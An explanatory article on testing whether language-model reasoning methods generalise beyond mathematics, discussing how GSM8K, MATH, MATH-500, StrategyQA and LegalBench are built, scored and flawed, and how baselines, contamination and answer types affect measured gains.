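# Testing whether a language-model reasoning method works across different kinds of task

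## What it means to say a reasoning method works in general

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates more text, called the completion. Researchers measure what a model can do by testing it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The questions in a reasoning benchmark take several steps to answer, such as a school math problem about sharing cookies or a question about whether a federal court can hear a particular lawsuit.

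A reasoning method is a technique for making a language model answer reasoning questions better. It may add a sentence to the prompt, sample several answers and take a vote, use a second model to check the first one's work, or train the model further. Researchers develop many of these methods on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and then describe the result as an improvement in reasoning. Reasoning covers much more than mathematics, so that claim needs evidence from other kinds of task.

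### One question from prompt to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The reference answer is that each person eats 6 cookies.

The evaluator puts the question in a prompt, which may add an instruction such as "think step by step", and the model generates a completion. A good completion will look much like the worked solution that comes with the problem: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each. A small program called the extractor then finds the final answer in the completion and discards the rest. The scoring rule compares the extracted 6 with the reference 6 and records a correct answer. After the last question, the evaluator divides the number of correct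 answers by the number of questions.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, write the same process in symbols. A question q goes into a prompt I(q), the model draws a completion y from its probability distribution p(y | I(q)), and the answer is a = extract(y). The notation shows which part of the process a method changes. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, changes I. A voting scheme draws many completions instead of one, and a training recipe changes p.

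This process doesn't check the steps. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and those score the same as sound ones. The process can also count a correct answer as wrong, for example when a method leads the model to write "six" but the extractor looks only for digits.

### Method, baseline and gain

A score measures a model together with the way it is used. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) split an evaluation into a scenario (the task), a model, an adaptation (the procedure that turns a general-purpose model into a system for that task) and a metric. To compare 30 models, they kept the adaptation the same for all of them. Someone testing a method instead changes the adaptation and keeps the model, the questions and the scoring the same.

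A method's gain is the model's accuracy with the method minus its accuracy without it (the baseline), in percentage points. For example, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to write out full solutions to GSM8K problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test. When they trained it to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. With direct answers as the baseline, the gain from writing out the steps was 15.4 points.

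Their main experiment shows why the baseline has to use the same model. They trained a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. The baseline was a single solution from an ordinarily trained model. The verifier raised accuracy by about as much as a model 30 times larger would have, so a reader who saw only the final score could not tell whether it came from the method or from a larger model.

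### Task families and answer types

A task family is a group of tasks that call for similar reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems or legal classification. An answer type is the form a correct answer takes, which may be a number, a mathematical expression, yes or no, a label, or free text. Four benchmarks that differ in both task family and answer type make a convenient test set.

GSM8K and MATH both test mathematical reasoning. GSM8K contains word problems that take a short sequence of arithmetic operations to solve, and each answer is a number, so it can represent "algorithmic" reasoning, which means carrying out a procedure step by step. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of competition problems. Their answers are often expressions, so MATH can represent "symbolic" reasoning, which means manipulating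 such expressions. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, which is usually labelled "commonsense". It asks yes/no questions like the one in that title, and the solver must work out the unstated steps. The "specialist domain" benchmark is *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), which collects 162 tasks from legal work, many of which require a label as the answer.

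These labels are rough, especially the first two. Sprague and colleagues group GSM8K and MATH under mathematics and reserve "symbolic and algorithmic" for tasks such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin. Under their scheme, the four benchmarks cover three families, and a method that succeeds on both GSM8K and MATH has succeeded in only one. Law, by contrast, could be divided further. Guha and colleagues note that lawyers use "legal reasoning" as an umbrella term, and they distinguish six types of it. An evaluator has to decide how finely to divide the families and report that decision.

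Some evidence suggests that capability labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" carry little information. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks with different labels often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a label did, mainly because benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank the models similarly.

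But a ranking of models does not measure how much a method improves them. If a method added 15 points to every model's score on GSM8K and nothing on StrategyQA, both rankings and the correlation between them would stay the same, even though the method worked on only one of the two. The finding is a good reason to distrust labels and to vary the answer type along with the subject, but it does not show that a gain on one benchmark will carry over to another.

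### The general claim and the narrow claim

"This method improves reasoning" means that the method improves performance in every family of tasks that call for reasoning. "This method improves grade-school arithmetic" is about only one family, so one good benchmark is enough to test it. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are uneasy about treating results on its mathematics problems as evidence of logical reasoning.

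Success on one family of tasks only weakly supports the claim that a method works in general. A method will raise accuracy on GSM8K whether it merely reduces calculation errors or improves every kind of reasoning. The gain is nearly as likely under either hypothesis, so it does little to decide between them. StrategyQA can separate them because few of its questions require calculation.

If a method clearly brings no gain, or a loss, in one family of tasks, the claim that it works in general is false as stated, however large the gain was in mathematics. Sprague and colleagues applied this logic to chain-of-thought prompting. They described what they took to be a common belief, that it beats direct answering on nearly all reasoning problems, and reported results from task families where it brought little or no gain.

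The failure does have to be clear, though. When benchmark results conflict with a theory about a capability, the theory, the measurement or both may be wrong, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks that we should often doubt the benchmark first. For a reasoning method, this means checking for more mundane explanations before rejecting the claim that it works in general. The extractor may have misread the answers, the test may have had too few questions to show a gain of the expected size, or the baseline score may already have been too high to leave room for improvement.

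A method that fails on one family of tasks can still improve reasoning on average. That is a legitimate claim, but it is different from saying the method works in general, and it depends on which tasks are included in the average. If a method gained 12 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH, made no difference on StrategyQA and lost 2 points on LegalBench, its average gain would be 4.75 points, but a lawyer who adopted it because of that average would get worse answers.

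Success on all four benchmarks would not prove the general claim either. Freiesleben argues that no single task amounts to reasoning. Psychologists who measure reasoning in people include tasks such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning a search. When a test omits relevant parts of reasoning, they call the problem construct underrepresentation. None of the four benchmarks centres on planning. Liang and colleagues recommend broad coverage and an explicit list of what is missing, which seems the right standard here. Such a test can support only the claim that the method helped the tested models on the tested families of task.

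Published claims about reasoning have often been broader than the tests behind them. Sprague and colleagues observe that many "reasoning" methods had been evaluated only on mathematics. They cite a Mistral release that advertised better reasoning but gave results only for GSM8K and MATH, both mathematics benchmarks. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about claims for whole models, and ask whether strong mathematics scores show broad reasoning ability or just skill at mathematics tests.

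Practice has improved somewhat. Several 2026 papers on training recipes train on mathematics but also test outside it. *Taming the Thinker* (2026), which trains a model to reason longer only where that helps, reports substantial gains on two benchmarks of science and commonsense questions. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tests general reasoning and programming, and finds that the training methods it compares "maintain or slightly improve" the original model's performance, which it takes as evidence that reasoning patterns transfer from mathematics. But a maintained score shows only that training did no harm outside mathematics, and the claim that a method works in general requires a gain.

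### Two senses of robustness

Researchers use "reasoning robustness" for two properties. Robustness within a task family means that an ability or a gain persists when someone rewords the questions or changes the numbers in them, while robustness across families means that it persists when the questions require a different kind of reasoning.

Most work under that name concerns performance within one family of tasks. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model it tested lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the wording and numbers of GSM8K problems but keeps their logic. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) alters questions from a 500-problem version of MATH. In one comparison, a system built on a small model fell from 80.7% to 32.5%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 89.2%.

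The strongest models still have some of this trouble. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 elementary prompts in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right, four at each variant in a group, and the average for those five models was 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, so the shortfall is only partly one of reasoning. (Kelly and colleagues call each group of four variants a "family", which is much narrower than a task family.)

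These figures describe what models can do. To learn whether a method's gain is robust, an evaluator has to run both the method and the baseline on the altered questions and calculate the difference between their scores again. If the method scores 90% and the baseline 80% on the original problems, but they score 75% and 74% when the numbers in the problems are changed, the gain has shrunk from 10 points to 1.

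A method can be robust within a family of tasks but not across families, or the reverse. The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models works whatever the numbers are, so it should still help when the numbers in a problem change, but it is useless for deciding whether Aristotle owned a laptop. A phrase in a prompt might happen to add a point or two in all four families, yet stop helping when the questions are reworded. The four benchmarks in their original form test robustness across families, while testing it within a family requires altered versions of each benchmark.

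### Why a gain may stop at one family

A reasoning method may improve results on several math benchmarks but not on other kinds of task. The simplest reason is that it helps only with calculation. Solving a word problem involves planning, which turns the text into a series of operations, and execution, which carries them out. Sprague and colleagues traced much of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting to execution. Such a gain should appear on both GSM8K and MATH but shrink on tasks that involve little calculation.

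A method may also depend on the answer type. Self-consistency, which samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer, suits numerical questions because wrong solutions tend to scatter over many numbers while right ones agree. On a yes/no question, all the wrong solutions give the same answer, so voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time on that question. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so voting has no matching answers to count. Many training recipes have a related difficulty because they need a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains models to debate their answers, gives this need as its reason for concentrating on mathematics. Its math-trained models also did better on several multiple-choice and preference tests, but their gains on open-ended summarization were more modest.

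A method can also be tuned to one benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier did better with more candidate solutions up to about 400 and worse beyond that, probably because a longer search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They settled on 100, which captured most of the benefit. Both numbers come from GSM8K, and there is no reason to expect performance to peak at the same number for questions about contracts. Tuning can happen even when no individual researcher does much of it. Bean and colleagues note that when a whole field works to raise its scores on one popular benchmark, the techniques that suit that benchmark survive.

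Finally, the model may have been exposed to the test questions before, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely cause. Its effect on a method's gain over the baseline is less obvious than its effect on a score. If the questions were in the model's original training data, both the baseline and the method benefit, and the measured gain may be too large or too small. If the method introduced the questions, for instance through the data used in a training recipe, only the method's score rises. The whole gain may then come from memorization, in which case it will disappear on new arithmetic problems, even without testing a second family of tasks.

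## What GSM8K and MATH measure

GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, but their problems are hard for different reasons. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to follow a short story and do the arithmetic correctly. For most MATH problems, it also has to find an approach.

### GSM8K: following a story and calculating

Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers to write the first thousand GSM8K problems, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to collect the rest. The writers could adapt questions generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, or use them unchanged. To keep the dataset varied, the researchers measured how similar the problems were and told writers when they were reusing a template. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Evaluators report scores on the test problems and use the training problems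 to train a model further or as worked examples in a prompt.

A GSM8K solution takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In one problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk in the afternoon and has 24 gallons left. The question is how much she earned at $3.50 a gallon.

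1. This morning she got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. Altogether she got 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. She earned 176 × $3.50 = $616.

Someone who can do all of these sums could still get the problem wrong. The solver has to subtract the 18 gallons from yesterday morning's milk; subtracting them from the evening's 82 gallons leads to an answer of $665. The problem never states how much milk she sold, so the solver has to realize that it is the total minus what is left, and work out the total first. The calculation doesn't use the fact that she milks twice a day.

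A slip at any step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its slips are independent, it will solve about 92% of four-step problems but only 85% of eight-step ones. A method that halved the rate of slips would raise the eight-step figure to 92%, even if the model got no better at interpreting the word problems.

The mathematics in GSM8K is easy. Cobbe and colleagues say that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and that none needs a concept beyond early algebra. Some need a little general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. Most can be solved without a variable. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A solver can write x + 4x = 100, or divide the money into five shares of $20 and give Jeff four of them. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that the researchers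 had trained on GSM8K used the equation and correctly reached 5x = 100, but then gave x as 25 and Jeff's share as $100 instead of $80.

### MATH: finding an approach

Hendrycks and colleagues built MATH, the Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics, from 12,500 high-school competition problems, including some from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They assigned 7,500 problems to training and 5,000 to testing. Heuristics here are the rules of thumb that experienced solvers use to decide how to approach a problem. The researchers say that simply applying school methods will not solve most of the problems.

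MATH problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem is also rated for difficulty from 1 to 5. The first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. Evaluators can use these levels to see whether a method's gain comes from easy problems or hard ones.

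One problem is to find the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive numbers, a is larger than b, and ab = 8.

A natural first idea is to replace b with 8/a and find the minimum by calculus. This works, but it leads to the equation a⁶ − 24a⁴ − 192a² + 512 = 0, which is unpleasant to solve by hand. The reference solution starts by rewriting the top of the fraction in terms of the bottom:

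a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (a − b)² + 16.

If d stands for a − b, the fraction is d + 16/d. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so d + 16/d is at least 2 × √16 = 8. It equals 8 when d = 4, which happens when a = 2√3 + 2 and b = 2√3 − 2, so the answer is 8.

Each line of the solution is easy to check, but it is hard to think of rewriting a² + b² that way because nothing in the problem's wording suggests it. In the problem about Mrs. Lim, however, the operations follow almost directly from the story. A method that makes a model try several approaches might therefore help on MATH and do little on GSM8K.

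A model can choose a good technique and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a results page from a company that tests models, includes one model's attempt to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model found a useful identity and reduced the sum to 3 plus the squares of three cotangents, which it estimated at 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to about 9, but the model wrote 8, so it answered 11 instead of 12.

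MATH answers also take more forms than GSM8K answers. Some are whole numbers, but others are fractions such as 1/128, expressions with roots such as (1 − √2)/2, or multiples of π such as 600π. Reference solutions box the final answer with a typesetting command, which lets a program find it. The scoring program then has to recognise different ways of writing the same expression.

### Why researchers use MATH-500

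Many recent papers report results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues created it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which they trained a model to judge each step of a solution. They were collecting human labels on several solutions to the same problems and worried that their model would overfit the 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

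MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, and its mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full set. Flawed problems were as likely to be selected as sound ones, although *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses MATH-500 in its experiments, describes the set as "curated".

MATH-500 is attractive mainly because it takes less compute than the full test set. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives "cost and expediency" as its reason for using the smaller set. The saving matters most for methods that sample many solutions. At 100 per problem, the full test set takes 500,000 completions and MATH-500 takes 50,000. Lightman and colleagues also released their training data, which includes solutions to the 4,500 problems they had moved there from the test set, so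 a model trained on that data can no longer be tested fairly on the full set.

The habit probably continues because anyone who wants to compare a new result with recent ones has to use the same test set. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) study the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models, and give the switch from MATH to MATH-500 as an example of how the benchmarks in those results change.

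The smaller set gives less precise results, with each problem worth 0.2 percentage points. Its seven subjects and five levels make 35 combinations, averaging about 14 problems each, which is too few to tell whether a method helps with hard geometry, for example. An evaluator who cares about such differences should use the full test set, unless the model was trained on part of it.

### From 7% to 96%

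The first scores on MATH, in 2021, ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. The best came from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, after extra training on mathematics exercises. It solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of the level 5 problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and eight example problems with answers in its prompt, scored 5.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%) and got the other two wrong through arithmetic errors. The remaining four solved between 13 and 18. These figures are a very rough guide to human ability, because the sample was small and the time limit lowered the scores.

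Both teams estimated how large a model would have to be to do well. They assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 10³⁵ parameters for 40% of MATH, which they called impractical. Both teams used these estimates to argue that larger models alone would not be enough and that researchers would need better methods.

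They were right about that. By 2023 Lightman and colleagues had reached 78.2% on their 500 problems. They used a model built on GPT-4 to generate up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and their step-judging model picked the best one. Much smaller models later passed 40% with a single answer per problem. In tests by Vals AI on 500 MATH problems, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4%. This model is roughly 10²⁵ times smaller than the one in the forecast. Some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the problems, since, as Vals AI points out, the benchmark has been public for years.

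The leading models now solve nearly every problem. In January 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, Grok 4 second with 96.2% and GPT-5 third with 96.0%. First and third place differ by only two problems. Of the 60 models and settings it ranked, 26 scored above 90%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the leading models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

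Models also score close to the maximum on GSM8K. *VeRA* (2026), a study of ways to generate new versions of benchmark problems, tested two models on all 1,319 test problems, with one attempt per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97.1% and GPT-5 solved 96.7%. Some developers had already stopped reporting GSM8K scores by early 2025. Deveci and Ataman found that companies generally tend to use a benchmark less, or drop it, once their models score highly on it.

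A method can add at most 3 points to a baseline of 97%. Weaker models have much more room to improve. GPT-4o mini scored 72.6% on the Vals AI test, and the lowest model scored 25.4%. Both benchmarks can therefore still show whether a method helps a small model, but they show very little about its effect on the strongest models.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On MATH, as on GSM8K, a solution with flawed reasoning is scored as correct if its final answer is right. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, which attempted the problem above about a and b. It misquoted a standard inequality, introduced s for a + b, and then stated without justification that s²/2 + 2s² was equal to 8, which is the right answer.

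A bad argument can reach 8 more easily than (1 − √2)/2, so correct answers from wrong reasoning are probably more common where the answers are small whole numbers. Lightman and colleagues found a sign that such solutions matter when they trained models to pick out correct solutions, using two kinds of label for the same training solutions. One kind came from checking the final answer, and the other from a stronger model that judged every step. The models trained on the step-based labels chose correct answers noticeably more often. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though they suspect that MATH has more of these than other domains do.

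A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong final answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), includes a solution to a word problem about two sisters planting flowers. The model works out that each sister planted 10 / 2 = 5 flowers, then gives its final answer as 6. This scores zero, the same as a solution that makes no sense. A method that only got the model to copy its own result correctly would therefore look like an improvement in reasoning.

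Judging the steps takes much more work. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), annotators compared model solutions to 204 olympiad-level problems with official solutions and sorted the mistakes by type, such as a calculation error or an invalid step with an inequality. The set includes 58 proof problems. GSM8K and MATH have none because a proof has no final answer for a program to match, so neither benchmark can show whether a method helps a model build a complete argument. An evaluator with less time can at least read a sample of the solutions scored as correct, from both the baseline and the method, and count how many have valid reasoning.

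### Flawed questions and corrected editions

Some of the reference answers are wrong, and some of the questions have no clear answer. Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve every GSM8K problem, with no one re-solving their own, and repaired or discarded any where the answers differed. When they repeated the check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which they took as an estimate of how many were broken or ambiguous.

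Later checks have found at least as many flaws. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the reference answers to 1,000 test problems with those of OpenAI's o3 model and examined the disagreements. It found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% of the problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) ran a group of models on 300 test problems and inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 problems and corrected the answer to one more (9% in total), although their introduction gives the error rate as 5%. In one faulty problem, a farmer has ten stalls of cows but then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls".

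The higher figure is more believable, since testing more models produces more disagreements to inspect and so reveals more flaws. It is still a minimum, because a bad question goes unnoticed if every model gives the reference answer.

The same group produced GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test set that keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems and corrects some of the answers. Evaluators can use it without rerunning the model. For example, *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) rescores its existing GSM8K completions against the revised answers.

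A model can give the reference answer to a bad question, which is how models can score 97% on a test in which 8% of the questions are bad enough to remove. GPT-5 missed only about 44 problems in the *VeRA* test, so it must have matched the reference answer on at least about 66 of the 110 that GSM8K-Platinum leaves out. It may have interpreted ambiguous questions as their writers did, or the answers may have been in its training data.

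Flaws seem to account for many of the problems that the best models still miss. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 38 problems, and GPT-5 also missed 28 of them. If their mistakes were independent, the two models would have shared only one or two. Some of the 28 may just be hard, but when *VeRA* replaced each problem with a newly generated variant, the number that both models missed fell to 10. When scores are this high, a method that raises the GSM8K score may only be matching faulty answers.

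In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics to look for faulty questions. On a sound test, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get the others right. They used the results of 90 models to find the GSM8K questions that fitted this pattern worst and gave 50 of them to a specialist in mathematics assessment. The specialist found 16 faulty questions that the earlier revision had missed. A common fault was a reference solution that treated percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount each year.

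Many of the faults were in the scoring program, which in one case accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. About 30 of the first 100 questions had a fault, and in all but about two of those the fault was in the grading. Such errors can greatly change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after a revision of GSM8K.

The training problems contain errors too. *GSM8K (Fixed)* is a corrected edition of the 7,473 training problems, which is useful for methods that reward a model for matching the reference answers.

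The error rate in MATH is less certain. *ASyMOB* (2025) reports labelling and formatting errors of up to 5–10% for mathematics benchmarks in general, not for MATH specifically. On the Vals AI test, the best model scored 96.4%, so it was marked wrong on 18 of the 500 problems. Each of those may reflect an error in the model's answer, the reference answer or the scoring program. A one-point gain is a net change of five problems, few enough for an evaluator to check by hand.

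## What StrategyQA and LegalBench measure

StrategyQA consists of short yes/no questions about general knowledge, and the solver must work out which facts matter. In most LegalBench tasks, the solver classifies a given piece of legal text. Both benchmarks seldom require calculation, unlike the two mathematics benchmarks.

### StrategyQA: working out the steps

Geva and colleagues built StrategyQA from 2,780 questions meant to need a strategy, their term for a plan that the solver has to work out because the question doesn't state it. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", for example, the solver has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" has the same answer for the same reason, but its wording makes it nearly obvious what to look up.

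Every question comes with a decomposition, which is a list of simpler questions that lead to the answer. For Aristotle's laptop it runs roughly like this:

1. When did Aristotle live?
2. When did the laptop first appear?
3. Was that before Aristotle died?

Steps 1 and 2 require facts, so workers matched each of them with evidence paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph has to give Aristotle's dates (384–322 BC) and another has to say when laptops appeared (around 1980). Step 3 needs no paragraph because it only compares the two answers. Aristotle died about 2,300 years before laptops appeared, so the answer is no.

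No text lists everything Aristotle used, so the more literal plan of checking such a list for a laptop wouldn't work. Geva and colleagues wanted only questions a solver could answer from Wikipedia, which rules out "Does Justin Bieber own a Zune?" They also avoided questions without a definite answer, such as whether chocolate tastes better than vanilla.

StrategyQA questions average fewer than ten words and take about three steps to answer, though some take more. For example, to decide whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, the solver has to find out what kind of battery the car uses, what it is made of, what temperature that material melts at, and whether a microwave gets that hot.

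As a rule of thumb, the steps needed to answer a question are unstated if writing them down requires content words that aren't in the question. Two of the researchers checked 100 questions and judged that 81% needed several unstated steps. Most of the others also needed several steps, but these were stated in the question, as in "Are sharks faster than crabs?"

### How workers wrote the questions

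Earlier benchmarks of this kind often showed workers a paragraph and asked them to write a question about it. The workers tended to reuse its wording, so a model could find the answer by matching words. Geva and colleagues instead gave each worker a single term, such as "silk", taken from the title of a popular Wikipedia page. They also gave the worker a short description of the term and the answer, yes or no, that the question should have. When either answer had too few questions, the software asked for more. In the test set, 46% of the answers are yes.

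The software then tested each new question on eight models. Five of them stayed the same throughout, and the software rejected a question if at least four of the five answered it correctly. The researchers retrained the other three after every thousand questions so that these models would learn patterns in the workers' writing, and the software also rejected a question if all three answered it correctly. It rejected 3,305 questions in total, more than it accepted.

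This filter made the benchmark hard for the models of 2020, but it probably also favored questions for which the worker's intended answer was wrong, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Later checks found 55 questions with wrong answers among the 2,835 that passed the filter, and the researchers removed them.

In the first tests of StrategyQA, the researchers themselves answered 100 questions and scored 87%. They had access to Wikipedia, and for 14% of the questions they also chose to reveal the decomposition into steps. Most of their errors came from not finding the evidence, and the rest from ambiguous questions. Always answering no would have scored 53.9% on the test set. The paper's abstract lists the best baseline system at about 66%, but the highest score in its results table for a system working without human help is 63.6%.

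### Commonsense, recall and inference

StrategyQA is usually labelled "commonsense", as it is in *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026). That label suits a question about whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami much better than it suits "Was Hillary Clinton's deputy chief of staff in 2009 baptised?", because a solver with plenty of common sense may not know who that was. In a sample of 100 questions, the most frequent strategies involved physical, biological, historical and temporal knowledge, with none accounting for more than 13%.

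The first experiments give some idea of which part was hard. Geva and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and gave them different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 63.6% |
| The question and paragraphs found by an automatic search | 63.6% |
| The question and paragraphs chosen by people | 70.7% |
| Paragraphs chosen by people and a decomposition written by people | 72.0% |

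Giving the model the right paragraphs raised its score by 7 points, and giving it the steps added little more than 1, so missing facts were a bigger obstacle for it than missing strategies. Even with both, it scored 15 points below humans, so it must also have made mistakes in reading the paragraphs or combining what they said.

A current model contains far more factual knowledge than RoBERTa did, but the same ambiguity affects any gain on StrategyQA. A method that prompts a model to write down relevant facts before answering might raise the score by improving recall without improving inference. One way to check is to add the annotated facts to the prompt for both the baseline and the method, then measure the gain again. If the gain disappears, the method was probably helping with recall, unless the facts alone raised the baseline so high that there was no room for improvement.

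A yes/no answer can also be right when the plan behind it is bad. Geva and colleagues trained a model to write decompositions and gave it the question "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?" Its plan was to find the depth of the sea and compare that with how deep a lifeboat can dive. Lifeboats don't dive, but the plan still ends in a yes or a no. A plan this bad will be right about half the time, whereas a bad plan for a GSM8K problem rarely produces the right number.

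Guessing can raise a model's accuracy above the share of questions it can work out. Suppose a model works out a share *s* of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, with an even chance of being right. Its accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. A score of 70% would mean that it worked out only 40% of the questions, and a score of 80% would mean 60%. Under this assumption, a 10-point gain in accuracy means a 20-point rise in the share of questions the model can answer without guessing.

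### Disputed answers and missing test labels

When the StrategyQA researchers reviewed the answers to 100 random questions, they agreed with 94, disagreed with 2 and could not settle the other 4. Because the sample was small, the true share of doubtful answers could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

One of the paper's sample questions, "Can one spot helium?", has an answer that is open to dispute. The paper's answer is no, because helium is a gas with no colour, smell or taste. But astronomers first detected helium in 1868 as a bright line in the Sun's spectrum, and a solver who thinks of that may well say yes. A method that makes a model consider more possibilities could lose points on questions like this one.

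StrategyQA's official split has 2,290 training questions and 490 test questions, according to the dataset page of Ai2, the institute that hosts it. Different people wrote the two sets, so learning the training writers' habits does not help a model on the test set. Ai2 kept the test answers private, so researchers had to submit predictions to its leaderboard for scoring. According to a banner on the leaderboard site, shown for example on its *SciTail* page, the site would accept no new submissions after April 2025.

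Many researchers therefore test on questions outside the official test set, and their descriptions can be misleading. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) reports using "the full test set of 687 examples", and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes its 229 test questions as the original test set. Both sets were probably drawn from the 2,290 training questions, since they are exactly 30% and 10% of that number. *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (2024) took StrategyQA from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, then shuffled the questions and drew its own test set.

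Two papers can report StrategyQA scores for entirely different questions. Testing on a random slice of the labelled questions also means that the same writer's questions can appear in both the test set and the remainder, which matters for any method that trains on the remainder. An evaluator whose method needs no training can use all 2,290 labelled questions and say so. But those questions and their answers have been public since 2021, so contamination is a real possibility.

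Current scores are hard to establish for the same reason. The *Question Answering on StrategyQA* page on OpenCodePapers, a site that compiles published results, lists 76.4% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 90.4% for PaLM 2 with chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency in 2023. It also lists 61.9% for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical and scientific text. If the settings were comparable, the further training lowered PaLM's score on this non-mathematical benchmark by 14.5 points.

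CodeSOTA's *StrategyQA* page has only two entries, GPT-4o with 82.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 79.8%. Both are newer than PaLM 2 but score lower, probably more because of differences in prompts and test questions than in the models. Wizwand's *Reasoning Evaluation on StratQA* lists the highest recent score, 92.2%, for an unnamed proprietary model in March 2026. If about 6% of the answers are doubtful, a model with that score has almost no room left to improve.

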